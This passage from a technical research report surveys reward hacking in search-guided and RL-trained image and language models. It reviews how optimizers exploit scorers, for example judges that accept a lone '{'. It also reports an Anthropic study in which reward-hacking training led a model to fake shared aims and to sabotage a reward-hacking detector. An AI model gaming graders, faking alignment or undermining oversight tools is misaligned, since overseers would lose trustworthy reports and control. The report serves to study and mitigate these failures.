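where $\Delta$ is the difference in quality between correct and incorrect steps, and $\sigma$ is the scorer's noise. A ratio $\Delta/\sigma$ of 2.33 supports 16 candidates, or a width of 4, while a ratio of 1 supports only two.

The formula assumes exactly one correct candidate, however large the pool, but a larger pool usually contains more correct steps. In that case, as with best-of-N, noise that affects right and wrong steps equally doesn't lower accuracy, so it can't explain why Llama and Mistral did worse with search than without it. A more likely cause is that perplexity favors fluent, predictable steps whether or not they are right, a possibility Dalal and colleagues also raise. The trained scorer may also have a turning point beyond width 4, but they didn't have the compute to look for it, because a single run on one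 subject already took about a week on a GPU.

Length is exploited again in *From r to Q* (2024), which ran beam search on a summarizer already trained with reinforcement learning. The search kept the continuations to which the trained model assigned the highest probability. Two beams raised the win rate against a GPT-4 judge and shortened the summaries. With five or seven beams, the win rate fell and the summaries became much longer, even though the judge tends to rate longer summaries higher.

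### Scoring an unfinished picture

A partly denoised image is mostly static, which reward networks can't score sensibly. Most methods therefore score a prediction of the finished picture. Rearranging the noising recipe from the start of this report gives it in one step:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - b_t\,\hat{\epsilon}}{a_t},$$

where $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the network's estimate of the noise, and $a_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}$ and $b_t = \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}$ are the recipe's weights on the clean image and the noise. (The schedule's $\bar{\alpha}_t$ has nothing to do with the $\alpha$ that sets the strength of the reward.) The prediction is an average over all the pictures that the noisy image might become. Early in generation that average is a blur. Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, checked such predictions on simple two-dimensional data and found them accurate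 near the end of denoising but essentially random near the start.

Scoring the average picture would give the wrong value even if that picture were sharp. Suppose half the possible pictures have a reward of 0 and half have a reward of 2, with $\alpha = 1$. The correct value on the reward scale is $\ln\frac{1 + e^2}{2} \approx 1.43$, while the average reward is 1 and the reward of the averaged picture could be anything. Approximate samplers miss the tilted distribution because they base early decisions on estimates like these last two, and they can end up with too little reward or too much, depending on the method.

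**Gradient guidance.** If the reward network is differentiable, its gradient gives the small change to the image that raises the score fastest. Gradient guidance adds this change at every denoising step:

$$x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu_t + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\alpha}\,\nabla_{x_t}\hat{R}(\hat{x}_0),\ \sigma_t^2 I\right).$$

Without the gradient term this is an ordinary denoising step, with mean $\mu_t$ and fresh noise of variance $\sigma_t^2$.

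Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) denoises a population of images, called particles, in parallel. At intervals it gives each particle a weight that grows exponentially with its predicted reward. It then draws a new population in proportion to the weights, so promising images get copied and poor ones disappear. The simplest version needs no gradients, because only the base model's own denoising steps change the particles.

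SMC samples exactly from the target only with infinitely many particles. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (Oh, Kim and Lee, 2026) points out that the number needed can grow exponentially with the KL divergence between the distribution SMC draws from and its target. At 10 nats, that would be on the order of $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ particles. With fewer, the weights can degenerate. If $\alpha = 0.1$, a particle whose predicted reward is one point above another's gets about 22,000 times the weight, and its copies soon fill the population. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this inefficiency to using the reward mainly after the particles have moved. Its method trains an extra function to steer the moves.

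**Tree search.** Gradient guidance and ordinary SMC never revise an early decision. Jain and colleagues' Diffusion Tree Sampling does, by storing every denoising path in a tree. Each round has four stages:

1. Starting from pure noise, follow existing branches, choosing those with higher estimated values more often.
2. Add a new branch by taking a random denoising step.
3. Denoise that branch to a finished picture and score it.
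4. Pass the score back up the path, updating the estimate at each earlier point.

The method scores real pictures instead of blurry predictions, and with unlimited rounds it would sample exactly from the target. *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) combines more traditional breadth-first and depth-first searches with small local refinements of the image.

### Hacking without gradients

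Jain and colleagues compared a greedy version of their tree search with gradient-free SMC on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the names of 45 animals as prompts. The reward was an aesthetic score from a network that predicts how attractive people will find an image, without using the prompt. SMC reached the highest scores at every compute budget, but its images were visibly over-optimized on all the prompts. Tree search scored lower, and its images still matched the prompts. The evidence for this contrast is the images, since the paper plots no held-out score for this test.

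They suggest that tree search resists hacking because it averages $e^{\hat{R}/\alpha}$ over the branches below each point, so a rare exploit adds little. But this protection depends on $\alpha$. Suppose one finished picture in a thousand scores 5 points above the rest. With $\alpha = 1$, this raises the estimated value by only 0.14, but with $\alpha = 0.1$ it raises it by 4.3, close to the 5 points it would rise if every picture were an exploit. Averaging also can't be the whole explanation, because in a text experiment Jain and colleagues got their best results by passing back the maximum instead of an average, and the outputs were still more varied than SMC's.

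In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found similar exploitation in gradient-free search and called it verifier hacking. They compared random search, which is best-of-N over starting noises, with two local methods. One makes small changes to a starting noise over repeated runs. The other, search over paths, works within a run. It adds some noise back to a partly denoised image, denoises it in several ways, and keeps the best candidates.

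On ImageNet, where the model generates pictures of a requested class, random search with a classifier as the scorer made individual images easier to recognize but reduced their variety. The local methods lost less variety. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to random search covering the whole noise space, which makes it converge faster on the scorer's bias.

They then tested FLUX.1-dev, a newer text-to-image model, on 200 varied prompts, using about as much computation per prompt as generating 96 ordinary images. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, and ImageReward is a network trained on human preferences. The grader is a general-purpose AI model that rates overall quality from 0 to 100.

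| Search | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Random, for aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| Over paths, for aesthetic score | 6.31 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 85.86 |
| Random, for CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| Over paths, for CLIPScore | 5.71 | 0.81 | 1.14 | 85.45 |

Searching for either quality slightly reduced the other, while the grader's rating rose in every case. Step-by-step search did not clearly protect against this trade-off. It reached slightly lower target scores than random search, and its ImageReward and grader ratings were lower too. The harm was clearer on a benchmark that checks whether images follow their prompts. Random search for a high aesthetic score lowered results in five of six categories, with the texture score falling from 0.629 to 0.583, while random search for a high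 ImageReward improved all six.

Ma and colleagues argue that their selected images stay within what the base model has learned, because the search never alters the model's denoising predictions. That fits the modest losses, but it doesn't explain the severe over-optimization that Jain and colleagues saw with gradient-free SMC. Repeated selection could explain it. One round of best-of-100 can make a finished picture at most 100 times more common, whereas five rounds of selection in a population of 100 can make a sequence of five unlikely developments up to $100^5$, or ten billion, times more common, provided the score rises at each stage.

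### Why gradients find adversarial images

There are exploits that no realistic amount of selection would find. An adversarial image, for example, contains a faint pattern that sharply changes a network's output but means little or nothing to a person. Reward networks are vulnerable to such patterns because many tiny changes can add up to a large change in score.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 represents a picture as 16,384 numbers before converting it to pixels. Small changes to these numbers change the reward roughly in proportion. Random noise shifts some numbers in directions that raise the reward and others in directions that lower it, so most of its effect cancels out. The gradient shifts every number in the direction that raises the reward. A gradient step of the same overall size as the noise raises the reward by $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$ times the standard deviation of the noise's effect. Random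 noise has less than a one in $10^{3500}$ chance of doing as well, so even a ten-billion-fold boost to that chance from resampling makes no practical difference.

*Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) warns that both sampling and maximization in such large, unstructured spaces can satisfy a reward through "non-semantic noise perturbations". Based on the calculation, this warning seems to apply mainly to methods that follow gradients, including several of the samplers. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) similarly attributes part of the over-optimization in training image generators to the reward model's "brittle gradient signal".

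**Direct Trajectory Optimization.** In ordinary guidance the gradient passes through the denoising network, and later denoising steps may remove some of the pattern. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, dropped the first of these constraints to save computation. Their method generates an image once and records the starting noise and the noise estimate $\epsilon_t$ at every step. It then treats all of these as free variables, changes them along the reward's gradient, and repeats this ten times. After each change, it pulls the estimates back towards the network's own prediction $\epsilon'_t$:

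$$\hat{\epsilon}_t = \epsilon'_t + w_t\,(\epsilon_t - \epsilon'_t).$$

A weight $w_t$ of 1 keeps the optimized value, and a weight of 0 restores the network's prediction. Zhang and colleagues set $w_t$ close to 0 at the start of denoising, raised it to one half by the midpoint, and used 1 after that. They optimized HPSv2, a network trained on human preferences between images, and ran variants of the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

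| Method | HPSv2 (optimized) | ImageReward (held out) | CLIPScore (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.48 | 0.015 | 28.98 |
| Best of 10 | 27.48 | 0.565 | 30.21 |
| Gradient steps on the finished image only | 34.06 | 0.255 | 29.91 |
| Full method without the pull | 44.49 | −0.038 | 26.98 |
| Full method | 40.75 | 0.702 | 30.51 |

Changing only the finished image raised HPSv2 more than twice as much as best-of-10 did, but raised ImageReward less than half as much. The full method without the pull had the highest proxy reward, but both of its held-out scores fell below the base model's, so it meets even Laidlaw and colleagues' strict definition of reward hacking. Its images became visibly noisy, and their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of images differs statistically from real photographs, rose from 135 to 236. With the pull, FID was 131. The variants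 with and without the pull used the same gradients and number of steps, so the pull accounts for the difference.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the full method brings real improvement without overfitting to the reward, but their results on the stronger Stable Diffusion 3 only partly support this. On that model, the method raised HPSv2 by 14.1 points, compared with 2.4 for best-of-10, but it did not do significantly better on two of the held-out measures. ImageReward rose by 0.18 with the full method and 0.16 with best-of-10, and VQAScore, another test of whether images match their prompts, also showed no significant difference. The full method did raise scores from PickScore, a second preference model, significantly more than best-of-10 did, although PickScore may share errors with HPSv2.

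The gap was wider when they optimized CLIPScore instead, which rose from 29.5 to 45.6 while HPSv2 stayed flat and ImageReward ended below the best-of-10 result. Human ratings of the HPSv2-optimized Stable Diffusion 3 images were more favorable, though the gain and the sample were both small. Two raters scored 50 images per method from 1 to 5, giving the optimized images an average of 4.26, compared with 4.14 for best-of-10 and 4.04 for the base model.

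### Does hacking depend more on gradients or on the amount of search?

Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization*, combined the two. Their method, Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS), moves each particle along the reward's gradient and then resamples. The resampling weights include a penalty for moves the base model would rarely make. DAS also uses tempering, which multiplies the reward by a factor that grows from 0 to 1 during denoising, so the reward has little influence while predictions are still unreliable.

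When the target was the aesthetic score, the version without tempering over-optimized even with 32 particles, and its ImageReward was low. The tempered version also used gradients but needed only 4 or 8 particles to score high on both measures. In the same tests, pure gradient guidance kept images varied and held-out scores good, but barely raised the target reward.

Kim and colleagues also tested DAS with only 1,024 queries to the aesthetic scorer, so it had to learn a substitute scorer from the results. DAS scored 6.77 on aesthetics, the proxy reward, and 1.25 on ImageReward, a held-out measure of quality. A method that trained the generator's weights on a similar substitute had almost the same aesthetic score, 6.88, but a much lower ImageReward, −0.31.

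An experiment by Jain and colleagues comes closest to separating the effect of gradients from that of search. Five methods, each given a million network evaluations, steered one model towards each of the ten image classes in CIFAR-10, with a classifier's log-probability as the reward. The table shows the average log-probabilities, converted to percentages, and the FID between the generated images and real ones of the same class.

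| Method | Uses gradients | Selection | Classifier's probability | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion posterior sampling | Yes | None | 99.8% | 0.486 |
| Twisted diffusion sampling | Yes | Resampling | 95.5% | 0.487 |
| SMC | No | Resampling | 90.3% | 0.313 |
| DAS | Yes | Resampling, with tempering | 55.8% | 0.241 |
| Diffusion Tree Sampling | No | Tree search | 73.7% | 0.195 |

Adding gradients to resampling made the images less realistic, but adding tempering as well, as DAS does, made them more realistic than resampling alone. DAS also gained much less reward, so some of its advantage in realism comes from optimizing less. Tree search beat DAS on both reward and realism, so optimizing less doesn't explain its result. Its FID also improved as its compute budget grew, just as wider beams helped Dalal and colleagues' models when the scorer was good.

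Whether hacking occurs depends mostly on how far the method lets the reward override the base model and how accurately it scores unfinished outputs. Using gradients or searching more doesn't decide the outcome by itself. Gradient-free methods hacked the aesthetic score, while gradient methods raised held-out scores when constrained to stay close to the base model. More search helps when the method limits the reward's influence and scores unfinished outputs accurately, but otherwise it amplifies the scoring errors.

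Gradients affect how quickly hacking happens and what it looks like. On Stable Diffusion 3, ten gradient steps raised HPSv2 about six times as much as best-of-10 did, so a developer has far less time to stop optimizing before hacking begins. Gradient methods that weren't constrained enough produced noise and images unlike anything the base model makes, which a person can often spot in a single picture. Gradient-free search more often produced plausible pictures that ignored part of the prompt or all looked alike, and a person can notice the lack of variety only by comparing many outputs.

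## What happens when a reward trains the weights?

Best-of-N starts from the same model on every request, but training changes the model itself. A response that earns a high reward becomes slightly more likely, and it can earn reward again each time the model produces it.

### How one training update works

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a common way to train a language model on a reward. One update has five steps:

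1. Take a prompt $x$ and sample a group of $G$ responses from the current model.
2. Score each response, which gives the rewards $\hat{R}_1, \dots, \hat{R}_G$.
3. Convert each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the response stands above or below the rest of its group.
4. For each response, find the change in the weights that would make it more likely. Multiply that change by the response's advantage, and average over the group.
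5. Move the weights a small step in the resulting direction, discard the responses, and start again with the updated model.

In symbols, the advantage and the direction of the update are

$$A_i = \frac{\hat{R}_i - \text{mean}(\hat{R})}{\text{std}(\hat{R})}, \qquad \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Many versions also limit how much one update can change a response's probability, and some add a KL penalty.

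Suppose an automatic checker accepts one of eight responses. The accepted response gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If the checker accepts seven, each accepted response gets only 0.38. A success therefore moves the weights most on prompts where the model usually fails. If all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the weights don't move.

### How a rare exploit becomes common

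Training has no ceiling like best-of-N's factor of N, because each update starts from the result of the previous one.

As a rough illustration, suppose that each update uses 256 responses and that every rewarded appearance of an exploit raises its odds by 3%. An exploit that starts at one response in 1,000 appears about once every four updates at first. It reaches one response in ten after about 130 updates, then spreads very quickly because it appears in every batch. Best-of-100 would return this exploit on roughly one request in ten, but that rate would never rise.

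In this picture, the number of updates an exploit needs to become common depends heavily on its starting rate. An exploit that starts at one in 2,000 needs about 265 updates to reach one in ten, while one that starts at one in a million needs about 130,000, more than most runs include. Training can make an extremely rare response common, but only after the model has produced it.

Partial credit can help training find an exploit sooner. The exploit described earlier in this report depends on five choices, each with a 1% chance. If the score rises after each right choice, training can make the first choice common, then the second, and so on. If the scorer rewards only the complete exploit, all five choices must first occur together, which is the same one-in-ten-billion event as in best-of-N, unless training makes the separate choices more common for some other reason.

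### Training against a checker with a known error

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, built a task in which they could count every hack. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks.) The model had to convert six digits into twelve by following a table of rules. A correct answer needed all twelve digits to be right, but the checker looked only at the last two. Each prompt also included a hint with the correct last two digits but errors in the earlier ones, so copying the hint passed the check.

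The researchers first fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the checker would reject. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO without a KL penalty, using only 320 responses in total. On test prompts, averaged over five runs, the results were:

| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the checker accepts | 69.5% | 99.4% |
| Correct answers | 30.5% | 2.2% |
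| Accepted answers that are hacks | 56.2% | 97.8% |

The checker gives correct answers and copied hints the same reward, so best-of-N would have picked between them at random. If the prompts were equally hard, best-of-8 on the starting model would almost always have found an answer the checker accepts, and would have raised correctness from 30.5% to about 44%. Training with the same checker instead lowered correctness to 2.2%.

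Moya and colleagues explain the difference with a condition for when the hacked share grows. Let $s_H$, $s_G$ and $s_N$ be the average directions in weight space that make hacks, correct answers and rejected answers more likely, and let $q$ be the share of accepted answers that are hacks. In an idealized version of training, with exact gradients and tiny steps, that share grows if and only if

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G \rVert^2 > 0.$$

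The second term arises because hacks supply a share $q$ of the push from accepted answers. It is never negative, and it grows as hacks become more common, so hacking can reinforce itself. The first term measures the side effect on hacking of changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones. These changes may favor hacks even more, for example if copying is the easiest way to get the last two digits right. This term can also be negative, and if it is negative enough, the hacked share shrinks.

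Whether true reward falls depends on what share of accepted responses are hacks at the start. In a simpler simulation with a fixed set of possible responses, correctness rose throughout the recorded run when that share was 10%. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, which is the overoptimization pattern, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. The language model started at 56%. Moya and colleagues had deliberately taught it to copy hints, so their experiment shows how quickly training can amplify an existing hack but doesn't measure how often models start with one.

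Their paper also proves that no one can detect the hacks from the training record alone. The checker's verdicts would be the same if every accepted answer were correct, so the rewards, responses and weight changes would be the same too. Additional information about correctness can reveal the hacks. When the researchers checked every accepted answer and used the results to correct the updates, final correctness reached 97.2%. When they checked only a random quarter of the accepted answers, it reached 95.2%.

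### Which loophole does training find first?

Most scorers have many flaws, and training may exploit only some of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether a developer can predict, before training begins, which flaw will be exploited first. They used LLM judges that compared answers to math problems with a reference answer. Some of these judges accept a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct.

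Their predictor, which they call exposure, is the expected number of rewarded appearances per update:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times P(\text{model produces the pattern}) \times P(\text{judge accepts it}),$$

where $N$ is the number of responses per update, here 256. A flaw that the model never triggers earns nothing, and neither does a pattern that the judge always rejects.

They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO against seven judges. On its own, the model produced the 14 patterns they were tracking only 19 times in 174,760 responses. Three control runs from this starting point showed no exploitation in 300 updates. For the other runs, they therefore added the patterns to the model's fine-tuning data at rates between 0.3% and 4%.

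An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to spread was the one with the highest exposure. Predictions based only on the judge's acceptance rate would have been right in 6 of the 12, and predictions based only on the model's starting rate in 2. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues seeded two patterns and recorded their predictions before training. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six. In four of these runs, the pattern that the judge accepted less often won because the model produced it 3.6 to 5.6 times as often as the other.

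A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well it resisted exploitation. One judge graded ordinary answers with 97.9% accuracy, yet the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. Its developers had built it from a less accurate judge (93.3%), which the model exploited in only one run of three. The more accurate judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

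The timing fits the arithmetic above. The number of updates before an exploit spread was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure, and by then each pattern that spread had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. Exploits also spread only on hard problems, where the judges accepted about a fifth of all responses. The judges accepted almost two thirds of responses on easy problems, so an accepted exploit had less than half the advantage it had on hard ones.

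Exposure at the start doesn't predict which exploit will eventually dominate. In three of the four two-pattern runs just described, the second pattern overtook the first by update 300. Once the leading pattern makes up most of a group, it no longer stands out from the average, and a pattern that the judge accepts more often can gain on it. The study covers only one small model and patterns the researchers had seeded, so a larger model might find exploits that nobody was tracking.

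Comparing different training setups is harder than comparing patterns within one run. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs on programming problems with loopholes and recorded when hacks first made up at least half of the responses. Models that hacked more at the start did not always reach this point sooner. The same starting model could reach it at very different times depending on the learning rate, the number of responses per prompt and the order of the problems. Sampling more responses per prompt and ordering the problems from easy to hard each made models reach it sooner.

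Deng, Bie and Ponomareva fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the timing of reward hacking in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new setups. The simulator's median error was 11.3%. Repeated runs of the same setup varied so much that estimates from five real runs were off by 23.5%. The simulator assumes that developers can already recognize the hacks, so it can't help with exploits they haven't noticed.

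### Effects beyond the trained task

A model uses the same weights for every task, so rewarding a hack on one task can change its behaviour on others. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a pretrained model how to cheat on programming tests, either in extra training documents or in the prompt. One trick is to make the program exit early with a code that signals success. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on exploitable coding tasks from Anthropic's real training.

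The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also started to misbehave where there was no test to cheat. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. Standard safety training on chat-style prompts restored good behaviour in chats, but some misbehaviour remained when the model worked as an agent.

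Changing the training prompt greatly reduced the spread. In some runs, the researchers added a single line saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. They suggest that a pretrained model associates cheating with other kinds of bad conduct, and that explicit permission weakens the association.

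Two training runs can therefore have nearly the same proxy reward and the same rate of hacking but produce very different models. Because MacDiarmid and colleagues chose exploitable tasks and supplied the tricks, their study shows that such spread can happen but not how common it is. Best-of-N with the same tests could also return programs that cheat, but it would leave the model's behaviour on other tasks unchanged.

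### How a reward trains an image generator

There are two main ways to train a diffusion model on a reward. The first treats each denoising step as a decision, much like a language model's choice of a token. The sampler draws the next, slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ from a normal distribution whose mean $\mu_\theta$ comes from the network, so its log-probability is easy to compute:

$$\ln \pi_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) = -\frac{\lVert x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t) \rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}.$$

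The reward network scores only the finished picture. A policy-gradient method converts that score into an advantage and usually applies it to every step that led to the picture, making those steps more likely when the picture scores well. Denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO) was an early method of this kind, and later ones adapted GRPO. These methods work with any scorer, including one that checks whether the text on a sign is spelled correctly.

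The second way is reward backpropagation, which requires a differentiable scorer. It computes how each number in the finished picture affects the score and traces those effects back through the denoising steps to the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta \hat{R}(x_0) = \left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{x_0} \hat{R}(x_0).$$

A policy gradient finds good changes by comparing whole pictures, while backpropagation calculates them directly. The calculation in the previous section suggests that backpropagation should therefore find adversarial patterns more easily. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that one group proposed this explanation and that another saw its models lose variety and develop patterns specific to the reward. Neither is a controlled comparison of the two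 approaches, and models trained with policy gradients can also hack rewards severely.

### What image models learn to exploit

**Collapse under an aesthetic score.** Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, used DDPO to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 on an aesthetic score, with the names of 45 animals as prompts. The score doesn't depend on the prompt, so a picture of the wrong animal can score as well as one of the right animal. After 250 rounds of training with 512 scored images each, the model produced similar images regardless of the prompt. Gradient-free resampling hacked the same kind of score without changing the generator, but the DDPO training produced only the collapsed model.

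Unstable training can look like reward hacking. When the researchers used DDPO to train a model on more than 100,000 varied prompts, with the preference model HPSv2 as the reward, the model produced irrelevant pictures and sometimes pure noise. This was not reward hacking, because training failed to raise the proxy reward. The HPSv2 score on the training prompts fell from the original model's 0.269 to 0.246.

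**The exploit depends on the reward.** Hong and colleagues compared several rewards on Janus-Pro-1B, which generates images as a sequence of tokens, so their results extend the evidence beyond diffusion models. Training on a human-preference score produced vivid, oversaturated pictures that matched their prompts less well. Using an object detector as the reward, or a language model that judged whether the picture matched the prompt, produced simpler scenes built around the requested objects and lowered scores for aesthetics and human preference. Combining the preference score with the object detector reduced these trade-offs but did not remove them.

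Structural errors appeared under every reward, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one picture that had such errors and one that didn't. The human-preference score ranked the better picture higher in only 53% of pairs, ImageReward in 68%, and the aesthetic score in 42%, which is worse than chance. All three scores often missed these errors, and combining scores can't correct an error that none of them detects.

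Despite these flaws, every reward improved the model's ratings for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics on WISE, a separate image benchmark. Training on the preference score, for instance, raised the realism rating from 0.355 to 0.452. Whether the training led to reward hacking depends on how much weight the true reward gives to flaws like bent rackets.

**Normalization can amplify noise.** GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which can turn trivial differences into strong training signals. In a group of two images, rewards of 0.801 and 0.799 give advantages of 1 and −1, the same as rewards of 0.9 and 0.1. Images of the same prompt often score almost the same, so the model may learn from the scorer's noise. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, removed the division and found less damage to held-out quality scores,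 with nearly the same proxy reward. Most of the held-out scores still ended below the original model's.

### Does a KL penalty prevent hacking?

The usual remedy is the KL penalty. In its ideal solution, the relative frequency of two outputs $a$ and $b$ is

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\, \exp\left(\frac{\hat{R}(a) - \hat{R}(b)}{\beta}\right).$$

If an exploit and an honest output earn the same reward, the penalty preserves their original ratio. In Moya and colleagues' digit task, the ideal solution would therefore have kept each prompt's original mixture of correct and copied answers among those the checker accepts, much like best-of-N, instead of letting copied hints take over almost completely. The penalty protects less when the exploit earns a higher reward. Suppose an honest output is 99 times as common as an exploit, but the exploit scores one point higher.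 With $\beta = 0.1$, the exploit's frequency relative to the honest output grows by a factor of about 22,000, which makes the exploit 222 times as common.

**Evidence that the penalty helps.** PRDP, short for proximal reward difference prediction, trains towards this ideal solution. It generates two pictures, $a$ and $b$, for the same prompt and adjusts the weights until

$$\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_0(a)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(b)}{\pi_0(b)} = \frac{\hat{R}(a) - \hat{R}(b)}{\beta},$$

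where the probabilities cover the whole denoising path of each picture. On the 45 animals, PRDP with $\beta = 0.1$ collapsed just as DDPO had. With $\beta = 10$ it raised the aesthetic score well above the original model's, and the pictures still showed the right animals. Since the algorithm was the same in both runs, the stronger penalty must explain the difference.

But Deng, Wang and colleagues gave both runs the same amount of training rather than stopping them at the same aesthetic score, so the stronger penalty may have worked simply by holding the optimizer back.

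**A KL penalty may only delay hacking.** *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports that models trained with and without the penalty hacked in similar ways once they reached comparable rewards, and concludes that the penalty mainly changes how long hacking takes. Gao and colleagues similarly found that the penalty acted much like early stopping in language models. Adding a second reward for human preference also delayed the hacking, but it returned with enough training.

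The two results are compatible. PRDP's stronger penalty could have kept the model at a point on the path before the collapse, where a model without a penalty might have looked just as good. However, Liang and colleagues describe the similarity without measurements, so smaller differences between the runs could have gone unnoticed.

In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with several methods until its aesthetic score rose from 5.5 to about 6.0, then compared the resulting models on other measures. DPOK, a policy-gradient method with a KL penalty, did less damage than DDPO on nearly all of them. Its FID was 63 compared with DDPO's 95 (lower is better), and its images were more varied, but its ImageReward score was worse, at 0.79 compared with 0.90. The two methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the KL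 penalty.

Yan and colleagues' own method applies the reward only to the middle steps of denoising. In the early steps, the image is too noisy for the final score to be a good measure of any one decision. In the late steps, only details can change, which makes overfitting more likely, so the method pulls the picture towards what the original model would have made. When this method and DDPO reached about the same aesthetic score, its PickScore and ImageReward were higher than the original model's, while DDPO's were lower. Training methods this different can therefore reach similar proxy rewards with different amounts of hacking.

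**Penalizing only suspicious images.** An ordinary KL penalty also discourages real improvements, so GARDO, He and colleagues' method, applies the penalty only to images whose reward looks suspect. It ranks each image within its batch by the proxy reward and by two other scorers, ImageReward and an aesthetic score, and applies the penalty if the proxy ranks the image far higher than the other two do. This affects only about 10% of images. GARDO also periodically replaces the reference model with the current one and gives extra credit to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

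The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to render text correctly. The preference models HPSv3 and PickScore were not used in the training. Each trained model in the table had 600 steps of training.

| Training | Text score (optimized) | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 21.82 | 18.15 |
| GRPO, no penalty or division by standard deviation | 0.92 | 8.32 | 22.05 | 19.37 |
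| GRPO, penalty on every image, no division | 0.86 | 9.89 | 22.45 | 21.32 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 22.41 | 21.60 |

GARDO almost matched the text score of unpenalized training while keeping the held-out scores near their original levels. The diversity figures are weaker evidence, because GARDO's bonus rewards the same kind of difference that they measure. GARDO also didn't fully protect the held-out scores. After 1,400 steps, the text score had reached 0.96, but HPSv3 had slipped to 9.51, below the original model's score. In a second experiment, which rewarded images for containing the right objects in the right arrangement, HPSv3 ended at 9.27 with GARDO, compared with 6.73 for unpenalized training.

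The ordinary penalty keeps a model close to its starting point, which slows the learning of exploits but also of skills that the base model lacks. He et al. trained models to draw between one and nine objects and then asked for ten, which the original model got right 1% of the time. Training without a penalty raised this to 28%, training with a strong penalty on every image raised it only to 9%, and GARDO raised it to 38%.

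An ordinary KL penalty uses the base model's habits as a guide to what is good. It works best when exploits are rare in the base model and earn little more reward than honest outputs. Moya and colleagues prove that a penalty that relies only on the model and its checker can't guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct answers. GARDO adds information from two other scorers, which helps as long as they don't share the proxy's errors. That condition can easily fail. In Hong and colleagues' image pairs, the aesthetic score GARDO relies on was higher for the flawed picture 58% of the time.

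## What happens when a language model's instructions are rewritten for a score?

Prompt optimization usually rewrites a language model's system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before every user's request.

### From refining one answer to rewriting a shared prompt

Early research on reward hacking without weight changes focused on single conversations. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), a language model wrote an essay and, under a different prompt, scored it and suggested changes. The model then revised the essay in the same conversation, and the cycle repeated. Human raters scored the essays by the same criteria, and the researchers counted a significant divergence between the human scores and the model's as reward hacking. In an earlier 2024 paper, Pan and colleagues had instead looked for harmful side effects of repeated feedback.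 Wahi cites both papers as evidence that a model can exploit a score while its weights stay fixed.

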